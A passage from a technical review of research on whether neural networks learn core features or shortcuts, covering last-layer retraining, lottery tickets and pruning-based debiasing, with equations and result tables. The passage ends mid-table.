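On Waterbirds, nearly all of the success comes from pretraining on ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds came within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on Waterbirds did little better than guessing. (Before retraining, the latter's worst-group accuracy was 6.9%.) The Waterbirds training set has fewer than 5,000 images, which is probably too few for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds made even less difference to ConvNext, a stronger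 network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species. ConvNext scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a network learns features.

This weakens the most quoted evidence for the view. The Waterbirds results show that training on biased data doesn't necessarily destroy a core feature the network already has, and that the last layer can underuse that feature, but they show very little about whether a network learns the feature from biased data.

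CelebA is better evidence on that point. Training on the biased portraits raised the pretrained network's score by 15 points, and a network trained only on the portraits reached 85.0%. A comparison with an untrained network would still be useful, because the label is hair colour, and Hermann and Lampinen found that untrained networks can preserve colour very well. Izmailov and colleagues also found that training improved the core features on satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet pictures.

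In the X-ray task, networks had to detect collapsed lungs but could use chest drains, a treatment for the condition, as a shortcut. Retraining the last layer often failed to improve the networks. Izmailov and colleagues take this to mean that the last layer already weighted the features well. Alternatively, the networks may not have learned enough about untreated collapsed lungs for any last layer to help.

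### The joined images again

The hardest result for this view to explain comes from Shah and colleagues, who joined digits to photographs and found that networks used the digit to classify the images and ignored the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained from scratch. The top half of each image was a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which defined the label, was either another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck). The top half agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

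With 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, which confirms the original result. Blacking out the top half doesn't reliably test whether the network has learned the core feature, because a blank square has few white pixels, as does a 1, and the network's output might still depend on the top half. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained probes on balanced data. At 99% and 95% agreement, the probes recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, they still did well on digits and clothing, but not on photographs.

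Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on the zeros and ones, then fitted a new last layer to the joined images. The network had not been trained on any bottom halves before that, but its worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the photographs. For clothing and photographs, this is about as good as the probes on networks trained on the full images at 100% agreement, so those probes are no evidence that the networks had learned anything specific about coats or trucks. Training on the full images gave a clear gain only for the digits, from about 92% to 99%.

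This only partly answers Shah and colleagues. The network can learn the core feature, the photograph, well when as few as one training image in a hundred contradicts the shortcut, whether or not its answers follow the photograph. There is no good evidence that it learns the core feature when no image contradicts the shortcut and the core feature is much harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that the two sets of findings are compatible. When they repeated the experiments, they also left out the synthetic slab datasets, including the one in which networks memorised ambiguous examples even though a perfect but harder feature was available.

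A probe can also succeed while the retrained network still uses the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied images that joined a photograph and a digit, in a setting where standard training produced networks that used both halves. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect after standard training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative.

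Chew and Wang trace the remaining reliance to a step just before the last layer, where the network averages each unit's responses over the whole image. A unit often responds to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, and the average mixes the two. When they replaced the average with one that learns which places to attend to, and retrained it together with the last layer, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%.

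Mixing is not always a problem. If one unit computes $b+g$ and another computes $b-g$, their sum depends only on the bird. But if the units compute $b+g$ and $b+0.9g$, the last layer has to subtract nine times the first from ten times the second to isolate $b$, which amplifies any independent noise in the two units about thirteenfold.

In the newest work on the joined images, Yunis analyses the weights instead. He uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. In the first layer, each direction has one number for every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In the first, ordinarily trained network, the two strongest directions were digit detectors with little signal in the photograph half. In later rounds, Yunis blocked the strongest directions of earlier networks. He writes that by this approach networks "generically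 successfully pay attention to CIFAR", the half with the photographs, but this describes only the networks from those later rounds.

The weights therefore support Shah and colleagues. The only evidence of hidden knowledge about the photographs is the probe that told cars from trucks 65.1% of the time, and it is weak. The probe combined the activations of five networks from early rounds, some of which may already have had directions blocked. Yunis himself thinks the score is probably high because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. He gives no figure for an untrained network, whose random weights would also pass on some information about every pixel. The digits-only network of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 61.4% without learning anything from photographs, although it had a different architecture and the score was for the worst group. For networks from late rounds, which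 did use the photograph, the probe reached only 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so it barely distinguishes networks that use the photograph from networks that ignore it and is poor evidence about either.

### When training weakens the core feature

Training can also leave a useful feature harder to decode than it was at the start. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two properties, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. In every pair, the networks represented one property much better than the other, and it was the one that had been easier to decode before training. When colour and shape both predicted the label, AlexNet represented colour better, and some of its layers held less information about shape than those of the untrained network.

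This matches the result for the joined images at 100% agreement. When only one property predicted the label perfectly and the other matched the label at most 90% of the time, training always strengthened the perfect predictor or left it at its maximum. That fits the results of Kirichenko and colleagues at 99% and 95% agreement.

The experiment with 32 inputs is less favourable to this view. The harder of the two features, which required the network to combine several inputs, matched the label 90% of the time. The network nevertheless preferred the easy feature once that feature matched the label 80% of the time. A probe could recover the harder feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes hardly did better. The values of single inputs remained easy to decode, but the network had not combined them into the harder feature, so a new last layer could have made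 little use of it. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that such cases can be constructed, but that networks often learn the core features well in practice. The networks in this experiment were also trained on only 256 examples.

Wrong labels can cause the same trouble in realistic data. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied a two-layer linear network in which neither feature matches the label exactly. Let $\eta_c$ be the size of the noise between the core feature and the label, and $\eta_s$ the size of the noise between the label and the shortcut. The best fit to the training data gives the core feature a share

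$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

of the total weight, and the shortcut gets the rest. Suppose a single unit carries this mixture. If the core noise is half the shortcut noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8. To bring the core feature back to full strength, a new last layer has to multiply the unit by 1.25, which gives the shortcut a weight of 0.25. If the core noise is twice the shortcut noise, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The multiplier is then 5, and the shortcut's weight becomes 4. On new data, where the shortcut is only noise, the retrained network has to choose between a weak core feature and a great deal of noise.

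Ye and colleagues tested this by deliberately mislabelling some training images. They retrained the last layer of a pretrained network, with and without first training the network further on the biased data. On Waterbirds with correct labels, the further training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% label noise, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. It was already harmful at 6% noise, just above the 5% of images with misleading backgrounds. On joined images, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. The effect varied less on CelebA, where the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

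Low noise in the core feature is not always enough, however. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, the harder feature was more reliable, but the network still favoured the easier one. A theory of linear networks also can't account for a feature that needs a nonlinear combination of inputs. The optimiser matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, on a three-layer network trained with a complex core feature and a simpler shortcut. The core feature was considerably easier to decode after training with Adam.

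Last-layer retraining has had mixed results on medical images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images to create conflict examples for retraining and testing.

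| Group | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but caused many more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. The patch may not have been the main problem, since adding one to a malignant image barely changed the original network's accuracy. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, which could explain why the network missed so many cancers. A balanced retraining set would correct that imbalance whether or not it removed a shortcut. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes, so the network still responded to patches. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

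Le and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of individual units, though they caution that such maps may be inaccurate. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. If a network has many units of this third kind, its score isn't a sum of a lesion part and a patch part. Retraining the last layer can't separate the two responses, because it can change only the unit's overall weight.

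## Whether the solution is already in the network before training: lottery tickets

The evidence for the fourth view comes from trained networks, but the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns the network before training. If a small part of the untrained network is well placed to learn one particular function, the random starting weights might already determine which of the functions that fit the training data the network learns.

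Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task by itself. When trained alone from the same starting weights, this subnetwork matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They call it a *winning ticket* because its weights happened to start at good values.

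More exactly, let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $m$ a mask with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each weight that goes. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$, and the masked network does so at step $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that some mask satisfies

$$j'\le j,\qquad a'\ge a,\qquad \|m\|_0\ll|\theta|,$$

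where $\|m\|_0$ is the number of weights the mask keeps and $|\theta|$ is the number in the full network.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin look for tickets with *iterative magnitude pruning*:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
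5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

After $r$ rounds, $0.8^r$ of the weights remain, which is 10.7% after ten rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. The procedure takes a lot of compute, because finding a ticket in fifteen rounds requires fifteen training runs before the ticket itself is trained.

Their simplest test used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Test accuracy peaked at about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, with 13.5% of the weights left, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%, or about 9,500 weights. The gains were larger in small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

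To test whether the starting weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. On MNIST, with 21% of the weights left, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. In the convolutional networks, a ticket's mask with redrawn weights did no better than a random mask of the same size, so the mask was of little use there without its original weights.

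A ticket's starting weights do not have to be exact. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the starting weights barely affected the MNIST tickets, and with noise three times as large, they still did better than tickets with redrawn weights. During the full network's training, the weights that ended up in the ticket moved further than the others, which suggests that the tickets were not nearly trained at the start. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because pruning by size favours weights that have grown.

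### Rewinding and training recipes

The procedure was less reliable on deeper networks from the start. On CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19 or a small ResNet at the usual learning rate of 0.1. They found tickets in VGG-19 when they raised the learning rate gradually at the beginning of training, but for the ResNet they also had to use a lower rate.

The usual remedy is *rewinding*, which means resetting the surviving weights to their values from a little way into training instead of their starting values. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% of its weights removed. The full network's accuracy was 76.8%. Tickets rewound to step 5,000 reached 75.8%, while sparse networks trained from random weights reached about 70.6%.

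Frankle and three colleagues later offered an explanation. They trained copies of a network from the same weights but showed them the examples in different orders. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if the copies ended up in the same basin of the loss, with no barrier between them. Small networks trained on MNIST met this condition from the first step, but ResNet-50 met it only after some training. For large networks, the hypothesis therefore has to be amended to say that the mask works with weights that have already learned something from the data, not with the initial random draw alone.

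A second dispute concerns how well the full network was trained. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, point out that a ticket can easily match a network that has stopped short of its best accuracy. They give these CIFAR-10 results for a small ResNet at a learning rate of 0.005:

| Passes through the data | Full network | Ticket | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
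| 78 | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

Longer training more than doubled the gap between the ticket and the full network. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%, and the ticket did no better with its original weights than with redrawn ones.

Ma and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. A "jackpot" ticket must come close to the best accuracy the full network can reach under any reasonable training settings, and clearly beat both the same ticket with redrawn weights and a small ordinary network of the same size. They found no clear jackpot tickets and few borderline ones, such as one in a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10. Most of their networks for small datasets did contain "secondary prize" tickets, which match the full network only at a learning rate that is not the full network's best. They found no clear tickets of either kind on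 ImageNet.

They also suggest why the starting weights help only at low learning rates. When training is slow, weights that start large tend to stay large, so the starting weights are correlated with the final ones. This correlation disappears at high learning rates. Some of the apparent advantage of lucky starting weights may therefore be a result of slow training.

### Subnetworks that need no training

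Some researchers make a stronger claim, that an untrained network contains subnetworks that are already accurate. Zhou and colleagues found the first examples, which they called *supermasks*. They trained a network, made a mask that kept only the weights that had ended up large without changing sign, and applied it to the starting weights. With no further training, the masked network reached up to 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% for guessing. When they used gradient descent to choose the mask, without changing the weights, accuracy rose to 95.3% and 65.4%. Ramanujan and colleagues improved the search by giving every connection a score, using only the highest-scoring connections, and training the scores. Their masked networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary trained networks.

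Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that such subnetworks must exist if the random network is large enough. Take any ReLU network whose weights are not too large, with $d$ inputs, $l$ layers and $n$ units per layer, and call it the target. Now draw a random network with $2l$ layers and a width that is polynomial in

$$d,\quad n,\quad l,\quad \tfrac1\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\log\tfrac1\delta.$$

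With probability at least $1-\delta$, one can remove weights from the random network so that its output differs from the target's by at most $\epsilon$ on every input of length up to 1. The remaining network has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input $x$ by 0.3. This is the same as

$$0.3x=\text{ReLU}(0.3x)-\text{ReLU}(-0.3x),$$

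so two hidden units are enough, one for each term. A random unit can supply the first term if its outgoing weight is positive and the product of its incoming and outgoing weights is close to 0.3. If both weights are drawn evenly from −1 to 1 and the product has to be within 0.01, about 0.6% of units qualify. Among a thousand random units, there is a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. The mask keeps that unit's connection to $x$ and removes its other inputs. The second term works the same way with a negative outgoing weight.

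Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of units needed. The errors also add up over the $d$ inputs, so each error must be smaller when there are more inputs, and the layer needs many more than $d/\epsilon$ random units to copy a single unit of the target. The random network is twice as deep as the target because it uses two layers to copy each target layer. Later proofs require much less extra width, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size.

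The mask's ability to remove single weights matters. Malach and colleagues show that removing whole units from a random two-layer network is only about as powerful as training just its last layer. Earlier work had shown that a network trained this way cannot efficiently copy even one ReLU unit.

This theorem applies equally to every target network with bounded weights, so a sufficiently wide random network contains subnetworks for both the lung function and the hospital function in the X-ray example, and for both AND and OR. It also contains subnetworks that fit the training data but get every test image wrong. The presence of the intended function in the untrained network is therefore no reason to expect training to find it.

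### Why existence is not discovery

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. Later readers often mistook the conjecture for the finding. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a popular version in which one subnetwork is already decent at the task, and training strengthens it and suppresses the rest.

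He objects that pruning changes what the remaining units compute. Before pruning, the units of a dog-detecting subnetwork also receive signals from the rest of the network, so none of them responds reliably to dogs. Gradient descent is therefore not especially likely to strengthen them. He finds it plausible that random networks contain simple edge detectors, but not that they contain a working dog detector.

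Suppose a single neuron outputs 1 when $0.7x_1+0.9x_2$ is greater than 0.5, where $x_1$ stands for the lungs and $x_2$ for the hospital. It computes OR, but removing the second weight would leave the lung function, and removing the first would leave the hospital function. Both functions are "in" the neuron in the sense of Malach and colleagues, but the neuron computed neither before pruning, and the mask alone determines which one it computes afterwards.

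Abram Demski replied that requiring a single dog-detecting unit is too strict, because gradient descent could easily find a weighted sum of units that detected dogs. He also pointed out that a network may need only modest extra width to contain a suitable subnetwork, though he was unsure whether gradient descent can easily find a subnetwork just because it exists at the start. Vaniver thought the popular version less wrong than johnswentworth did, because every connection belongs to many possible subnetworks, good and bad, and the gradient roughly reflects how much that connection contributes to the good ones relative to the bad.

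The simplest objection, from Daniel Filan, is that the original experiments show that a subnetwork could be trained alone to high accuracy, but not that its weights reach the same values when it trains as part of the full network.

In place of subnetworks, johnswentworth suggests that the tickets are the functions within reach of a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the starting weights:

$$F(x)=f(x,\theta_0)+\Delta\theta\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(x,\theta_0).$$

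Training discards the functions of this form that don't fit the data and picks more or less at random among the rest. This is close to Mingard and colleagues' account, and it relies on the same approximation for very wide networks as the neural tangent kernel. As a commenter called interstice noted, the functions that individual units compute don't change during training under this approximation, so it cannot explain how a network learns new features. That is a serious gap in an account of whether networks learn to recognise the bird or the background.

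### Which solution a ticket leads to

If the starting weights decided the outcome, repeated training from the same weights should lead to the same ticket. Grosse and Backes (2020) tested this in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, running iterative pruning five times from each of five sets of starting weights. Runs from the same weights differed only in chance events during training, such as the order of the examples. The resulting masks overlapped about as much as random masks would. On a dataset of clothing images, with 80% of the weights removed, the overlap expected by chance was about 10%, and the middle layers came close to that.

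One set of starting weights therefore allows many tickets. When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, the masks overlapped more than they would by chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. This suggests that the starting weights have some influence on the mask, whatever the task.

There are two reasons for caution. First, some of the tickets Grosse and Backes compared were not winning tickets, because heavy pruning had reduced their accuracy. Second, tickets with different masks may still compute functions that don't differ in important ways. Grosse and Backes checked that the tickets' outputs were not identical, but they had no conflict examples to show whether the tickets used different features.

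Evci and colleagues asked instead what happens when one trains the same ticket again. They compared retrained tickets with the *pruned network*, the sparse trained network that had supplied the mask. The table shows how often each kind of network gave a different label from the pruned network:

| Network | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained ticket | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 2.8% | 20.3% |
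| Another network, trained and pruned separately | 2.0% | 16.2% |

The last row matters because a less accurate network will disagree more often simply by making more mistakes. On ImageNet, where the tickets had been rewound to step 2,000, the separately pruned networks were as accurate as the tickets but disagreed with the original pruned network much more often than the tickets did, so the tickets had relearned much of that network's particular function. There was also no barrier in the loss between a retrained ticket and the pruned network, whereas networks trained from new random weights did have one.

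Retraining a ticket therefore produces little new. Combining the predictions of five retrained tickets raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.9 points for five networks trained from new random weights. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed because they relearn the solution they came from.

The two studies fit together if chance mainly affects the first, full training run. That run reaches one of many solutions, and the mask and early weights then carry enough information to lead later runs back to it. On this account, a winning ticket is partly a record of what the full network learned, so its success is weaker evidence than the name suggests that the solution was there before training. A ticket from a network that relies on the background would also probably learn to do so again, though these experiments did not include a dataset with a known shortcut.

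### Tickets and delayed generalisation

The clearest case of a ticket preserving one function that fits the training data over another comes from *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training set and learns the general rule much later. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67, using 40% of 2,211 number pairs for training and the rest for testing. A table of memorised answers and the rule for addition both fit the training pairs perfectly, but only the rule gives the right answers for the test pairs.

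They made tickets from the same network at different stages of training, each time resetting the surviving weights to their starting values. Tickets made before about 25,000 passes through the data never fully learned the rule, and their final accuracy reflected how well the full network was performing when they were made. Later tickets did learn it, and their test accuracy rose almost together with their training accuracy instead of long afterwards. The same happened with a transformer and on several other tasks.

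Small weights could not explain the difference, since a full network that started with weights of the same overall size learned the rule much later. Having fewer weights could not explain it either, because when Minegishi and colleagues removed as many weights with standard methods that prune before training, the networks did worse than the full one. The mask itself must have carried information about the rule, and that information could only have come from the full network's training, since the weights had been reset to their starting values.

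In another experiment, they took a network that had memorised the training pairs and used Ramanujan's method to prune it without changing any weights. Test accuracy rose to 92% after 2,000 passes. This doesn't show that the memorising network was already using the rule. The pruning method chooses which weights to keep by gradient descent, which is itself a form of training, and Malach and colleagues proved that pruning random weights can produce almost any function. Continuing ordinary training with a penalty on large weights was also faster than pruning, reaching 95% after 1,000 passes.

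### Tickets in a toy network

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies small networks in which one can tell what a surviving weight contributes, which is not possible in most networks. Each network receives a list of inputs that are either 0 or 1, and must output 1 if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are 1. A hidden unit can detect a group by giving the group's four inputs positive weights. Units that count against an output of 1 develop a second pattern, with one positive weight and three negative ones.

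These patterns are hidden in the raw weights, because another layer first mixes the inputs together. Multiplying the two layers' weights reveals them. Bebchuk and Shavit could then count how many of the four signs were wrong at any point in training. For the patterns that each network eventually formed, the last column gives the share that started with at most one wrong sign:

| First layer | Weights in it | Test accuracy | Started nearly right |
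|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, full | 256 | 70.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| 32 units, ticket from the starting weights | 256 | 76.7% | 69.3% |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| 32 units, full | 512 | 77.1% | 59.4% |

The tickets kept half the weights in that layer and nearly matched the full network. The share of nearly-right patterns across all units and groups was 37% for both the random mask and the ticket from the starting weights, but the ticket had them where finished patterns later formed.

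This partly supports the original idea, since the patterns that a ticket completes tend to start near their final form. But a good start is not enough, because the full network dropped many promising patterns during training, especially in units where several competed for space. A retrained ticket also often rebuilt a pattern in a different unit, so it had not simply preserved particular weights.

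The study also supports the objection that pruning changes what the units compute. In one run, applying the mask to the starting weights created many new patterns and gave 85.6% accuracy before any retraining. Removing a weight changes how a unit responds to every group, so the patterns in a ticket's starting state may not have been present in the full network at the start. Bebchuk and Shavit do not claim that the same patterns occur in larger networks, and their task has no shortcut that a ticket could use instead of the intended function.

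A looser parallel comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a language model's activations into separate features. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, scored each feature by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. The top tenth of features after 5% of training averaged 0.82 at the end, while the bottom tenth averaged 0.47. Yang calls the comparison with lottery tickets weak, because the ranking emerges during training and the features continue to train together.

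### What a ticket has to match

A ticket wins if it matches the full network's accuracy on an ordinary test set. When a shortcut predicts the label as well as the core feature does, a ticket for the shortcut wins as easily as one for the intended function. (Searches for a "functional lottery ticket" therefore use accuracy on conflict examples instead.)

Pruning can remove the core feature without lowering accuracy. In the toy Waterbirds model, the score is $2b+3g$, where $b$ stands for the bird and $g$ for the background. The background always decides the prediction, so if it matches the bird in 95% of images, accuracy is 95%. Magnitude pruning removes the bird's weight first because it is smaller. When the remaining background weight is reset and retrained, the pruned model also gets 95%, so it counts as a winning ticket. But on a grey background, where $g=0$, the full model can still recognise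 the bird, while the ticket gives every image a score of 0.

When the core feature is harder to learn, a ticket that uses the shortcut can score higher on the ordinary test than one that uses the core feature. Suppose the photograph is the core feature in the joined images of Shah and colleagues. A ticket that classifies by the digit matches the full network, while one that classifies the photographs as well as GoogLeNet did when trained on them alone scores 4.6 points lower.

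## Whether a network that uses a shortcut contains one that does not: evidence from pruning

Pruning can remove either a core feature or a shortcut. In the toy Waterbirds model, where the score is $2b+3g$, removing the background's weight leaves $2b$, which labels every image by the bird. This doesn't change the bird's weight, so the trained model already contained a bird classifier. Several groups have tried this on real networks that use a shortcut. Success would support the fourth view, that networks learn the intended features but underuse them. Unlike last-layer retraining, a pruning mask can also cut connections in earlier layers, before the core feature and the shortcut mix in the same unit.

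In a real network nobody knows in advance which weights to remove, so researchers have to learn the mask from examples.

### Learning a mask on frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a widely used way to do this. They wanted to know whether networks divide into parts with separate jobs. They train a network, freeze its weights, and give each weight an adjustable number $l_i$. The weight stays in the network with probability

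$$\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}},$$

which starts at 0.9. At each step they switch every weight on or off at random with these probabilities, run the masked network on examples of some target task, and adjust the $l_i$ by gradient descent to reduce the error. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth approximation to it. A penalty steadily lowers every $l_i$, so a weight tends to survive only if the task needs it. At the end they keep the weights whose probability is above one half. The switches have to be all-or-nothing because a mask that could also rescale weights might change what the network computes.

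The mask depends on the target task. One of the networks studied added or multiplied two numbers, depending on a signal in the input. With a mask learned from addition examples only, the feedforward network tended to add even when the signal called for multiplication.

Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the network had used the weights in a mask by inverting the mask, which removed the weights it had kept and restored the others. In one experiment, a recurrent network computed two separate sums. Removing the weights for the first sum cut the network's accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left its accuracy on the second at 100%. In a feedforward network, the same test gave 20% and 94%. Both networks had specialised, using largely separate weights for the two sums instead of reusing what they had learned about addition. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning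 for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the wider evidence for such modules mixed.

Inverting the mask is less informative when a shortcut overrides the core feature. Removing the weights that carry the core feature may then hardly change the network's answers, even if the network has learned the feature well.

### The functional lottery ticket

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, applied learned masks to a network that used a shortcut. They coloured handwritten digits so that in training the colour usually indicated the digit. Standard training produced a network that relied on colour. They froze this network and learned a mask from images like those in the test, where colour was no longer a reliable clue. The resulting subnetwork relied on the digit instead. They conclude that unbiased subnetworks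 exist even inside biased networks, and propose a *functional lottery ticket hypothesis* that the full network contains a subnetwork that can outperform it when the shortcut fails.

It matters a great deal that the mask came from unbiased images, because those images, unlike the training set, showed that the label follows the digit and not the colour. With enough such images, one could also train the whole network, or just its last layer. The experiment shows that choosing among frozen weights is enough to get a network that reads the digit when the data make clear that the label depends on it.

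Zhang and colleagues also proposed a practical method, *modular risk minimisation*. It trains the full network, learns a mask, resets the surviving weights to their starting values and retrains them. Unlike the ordinary version, an "oracle" version uses information about the test data when learning the mask. To support the method, they describe a linear problem in which the shortcut is spread over many inputs. There, a classifier that uses few inputs does about as well on ordinary data as one that uses them all, and better when the shortcut fails.

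*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* argues against pruning only after training, because undetected shortcuts can cause the search for a subnetwork to discard core features. It proposes limiting the number of weights throughout training instead.

### Choosing a mask from biased data

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why the unbiased images were so important. They analyse a linear classifier in which one core input always matches the label and many shortcut inputs each match it with probability $p$. After a limited amount of training on biased data, every shortcut has some weight. Let $\alpha_i$ be the size of the $i$-th shortcut's weight relative to the core weight, and let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_i$ be the probabilities that the mask keeps the core weight and that shortcut's weight. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound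 on the masked classifier's training error, which falls as

$$\pi_c+(2p-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i$$

rises. On test data where the shortcuts are random, $p=\tfrac12$, the sum drops out, and the bound depends on the mask only through $\pi_c$.

Keeping a shortcut weight therefore improves the bound for the training data but not for the test data. If the shortcuts are right 99.5% of the time, $2p-1$ is 0.99, and the case for keeping a shortcut weight is almost as strong as for keeping a core weight of the same size. Adding conflict examples lowers $2p-1$, and once each shortcut is right only half the time, the training and test bounds are the same.

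This is a gap between two upper bounds, and the gap between the actual errors could be different. But as in the two-row X-ray example, the biased data give little reason to prefer a mask that drops the shortcut.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, modular risk minimisation did not help when it had only biased data to learn from. They trained networks on images of coloured digits, in which the colour matched the digit 99.5% of the time, and tested them on images with every combination of colour and digit in equal numbers. The ordinary network scored 62.4%, and modular risk minimisation scored 61.0%.

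Their own method, which needs no labels for the shortcut, scored 93.4%. It first trains a deliberately biased network and treats the training images that this network gets wrong as likely conflict examples. It then learns a mask for a second, ordinarily trained network, giving those images extra weight and pulling their activations closer to those of other images of the same class. Finally, it continues to train the weights the mask keeps.

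Because of that last step, the 93.4% doesn't measure what the original weights could do. Park and colleagues measured some of the effects separately on coloured digits with 1% conflict examples, using a different optimiser that gave a lower baseline. The ordinary network scored 43.1%. Further training with extra weight on the likely conflict examples, without pruning, raised this to 73.2%, and with pruning as well, it reached 84.8%. On the CelebA portraits, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for the ordinary network, 67.9% for the full method without pruning and 79.3% with it. Pruning helped in both cases, but most of the improvement came from changing the weights.

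### Removing units without changing any weights

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its method, BISE, prunes a trained network without changing the remaining weights. It removes whole units or image filters instead of single weights, so there are far fewer choices about what to remove. The digit network has 531,210 weights but only 240 switches for removing units or filters.

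The switches minimise

$$J=\mathcal L_r+\gamma\, I(\hat b;b).$$

$\mathcal L_r$ is the classification error, with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group. Suppose there are ten digits and the background colour matches the digit in 99.7% of training images. Each conflict image then gets a weight of 300 and each matching image a weight of about 0.1, so the conflict images carry 90% of the total weight despite being 0.3% of the data. After reweighting, predicting the digit from the colour is right one time in ten, which is no better than guessing.

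The other term penalises information about the shortcut in the network's activations. A small extra classifier learns to predict the colour $b$ from the activations just before the last layer, while the mask changes to make the colour harder to predict. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the classifier's guess $\hat b$ reveals about the true colour, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

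De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the reweighting and the colour term separately on digits with 99% agreement, where the original network scored 88.9%. A mask learned with neither term scored 91.9%. The score was 96.0% with only the reweighting, 91.1% with only the colour term, and 96.1% with both. Almost all of the gain over the mask learned with neither term came from the reweighting, as one would expect from Park and colleagues' theorem.

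BISE therefore needs a label for the shortcut on every training image. The headline results on digits also use an unbiased validation set to choose the best mask found during the search. These are the accuracies on images where the shortcut is no better than a guess:

| Training data | Shortcut matches label | Original network | Final mask | Best mask by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
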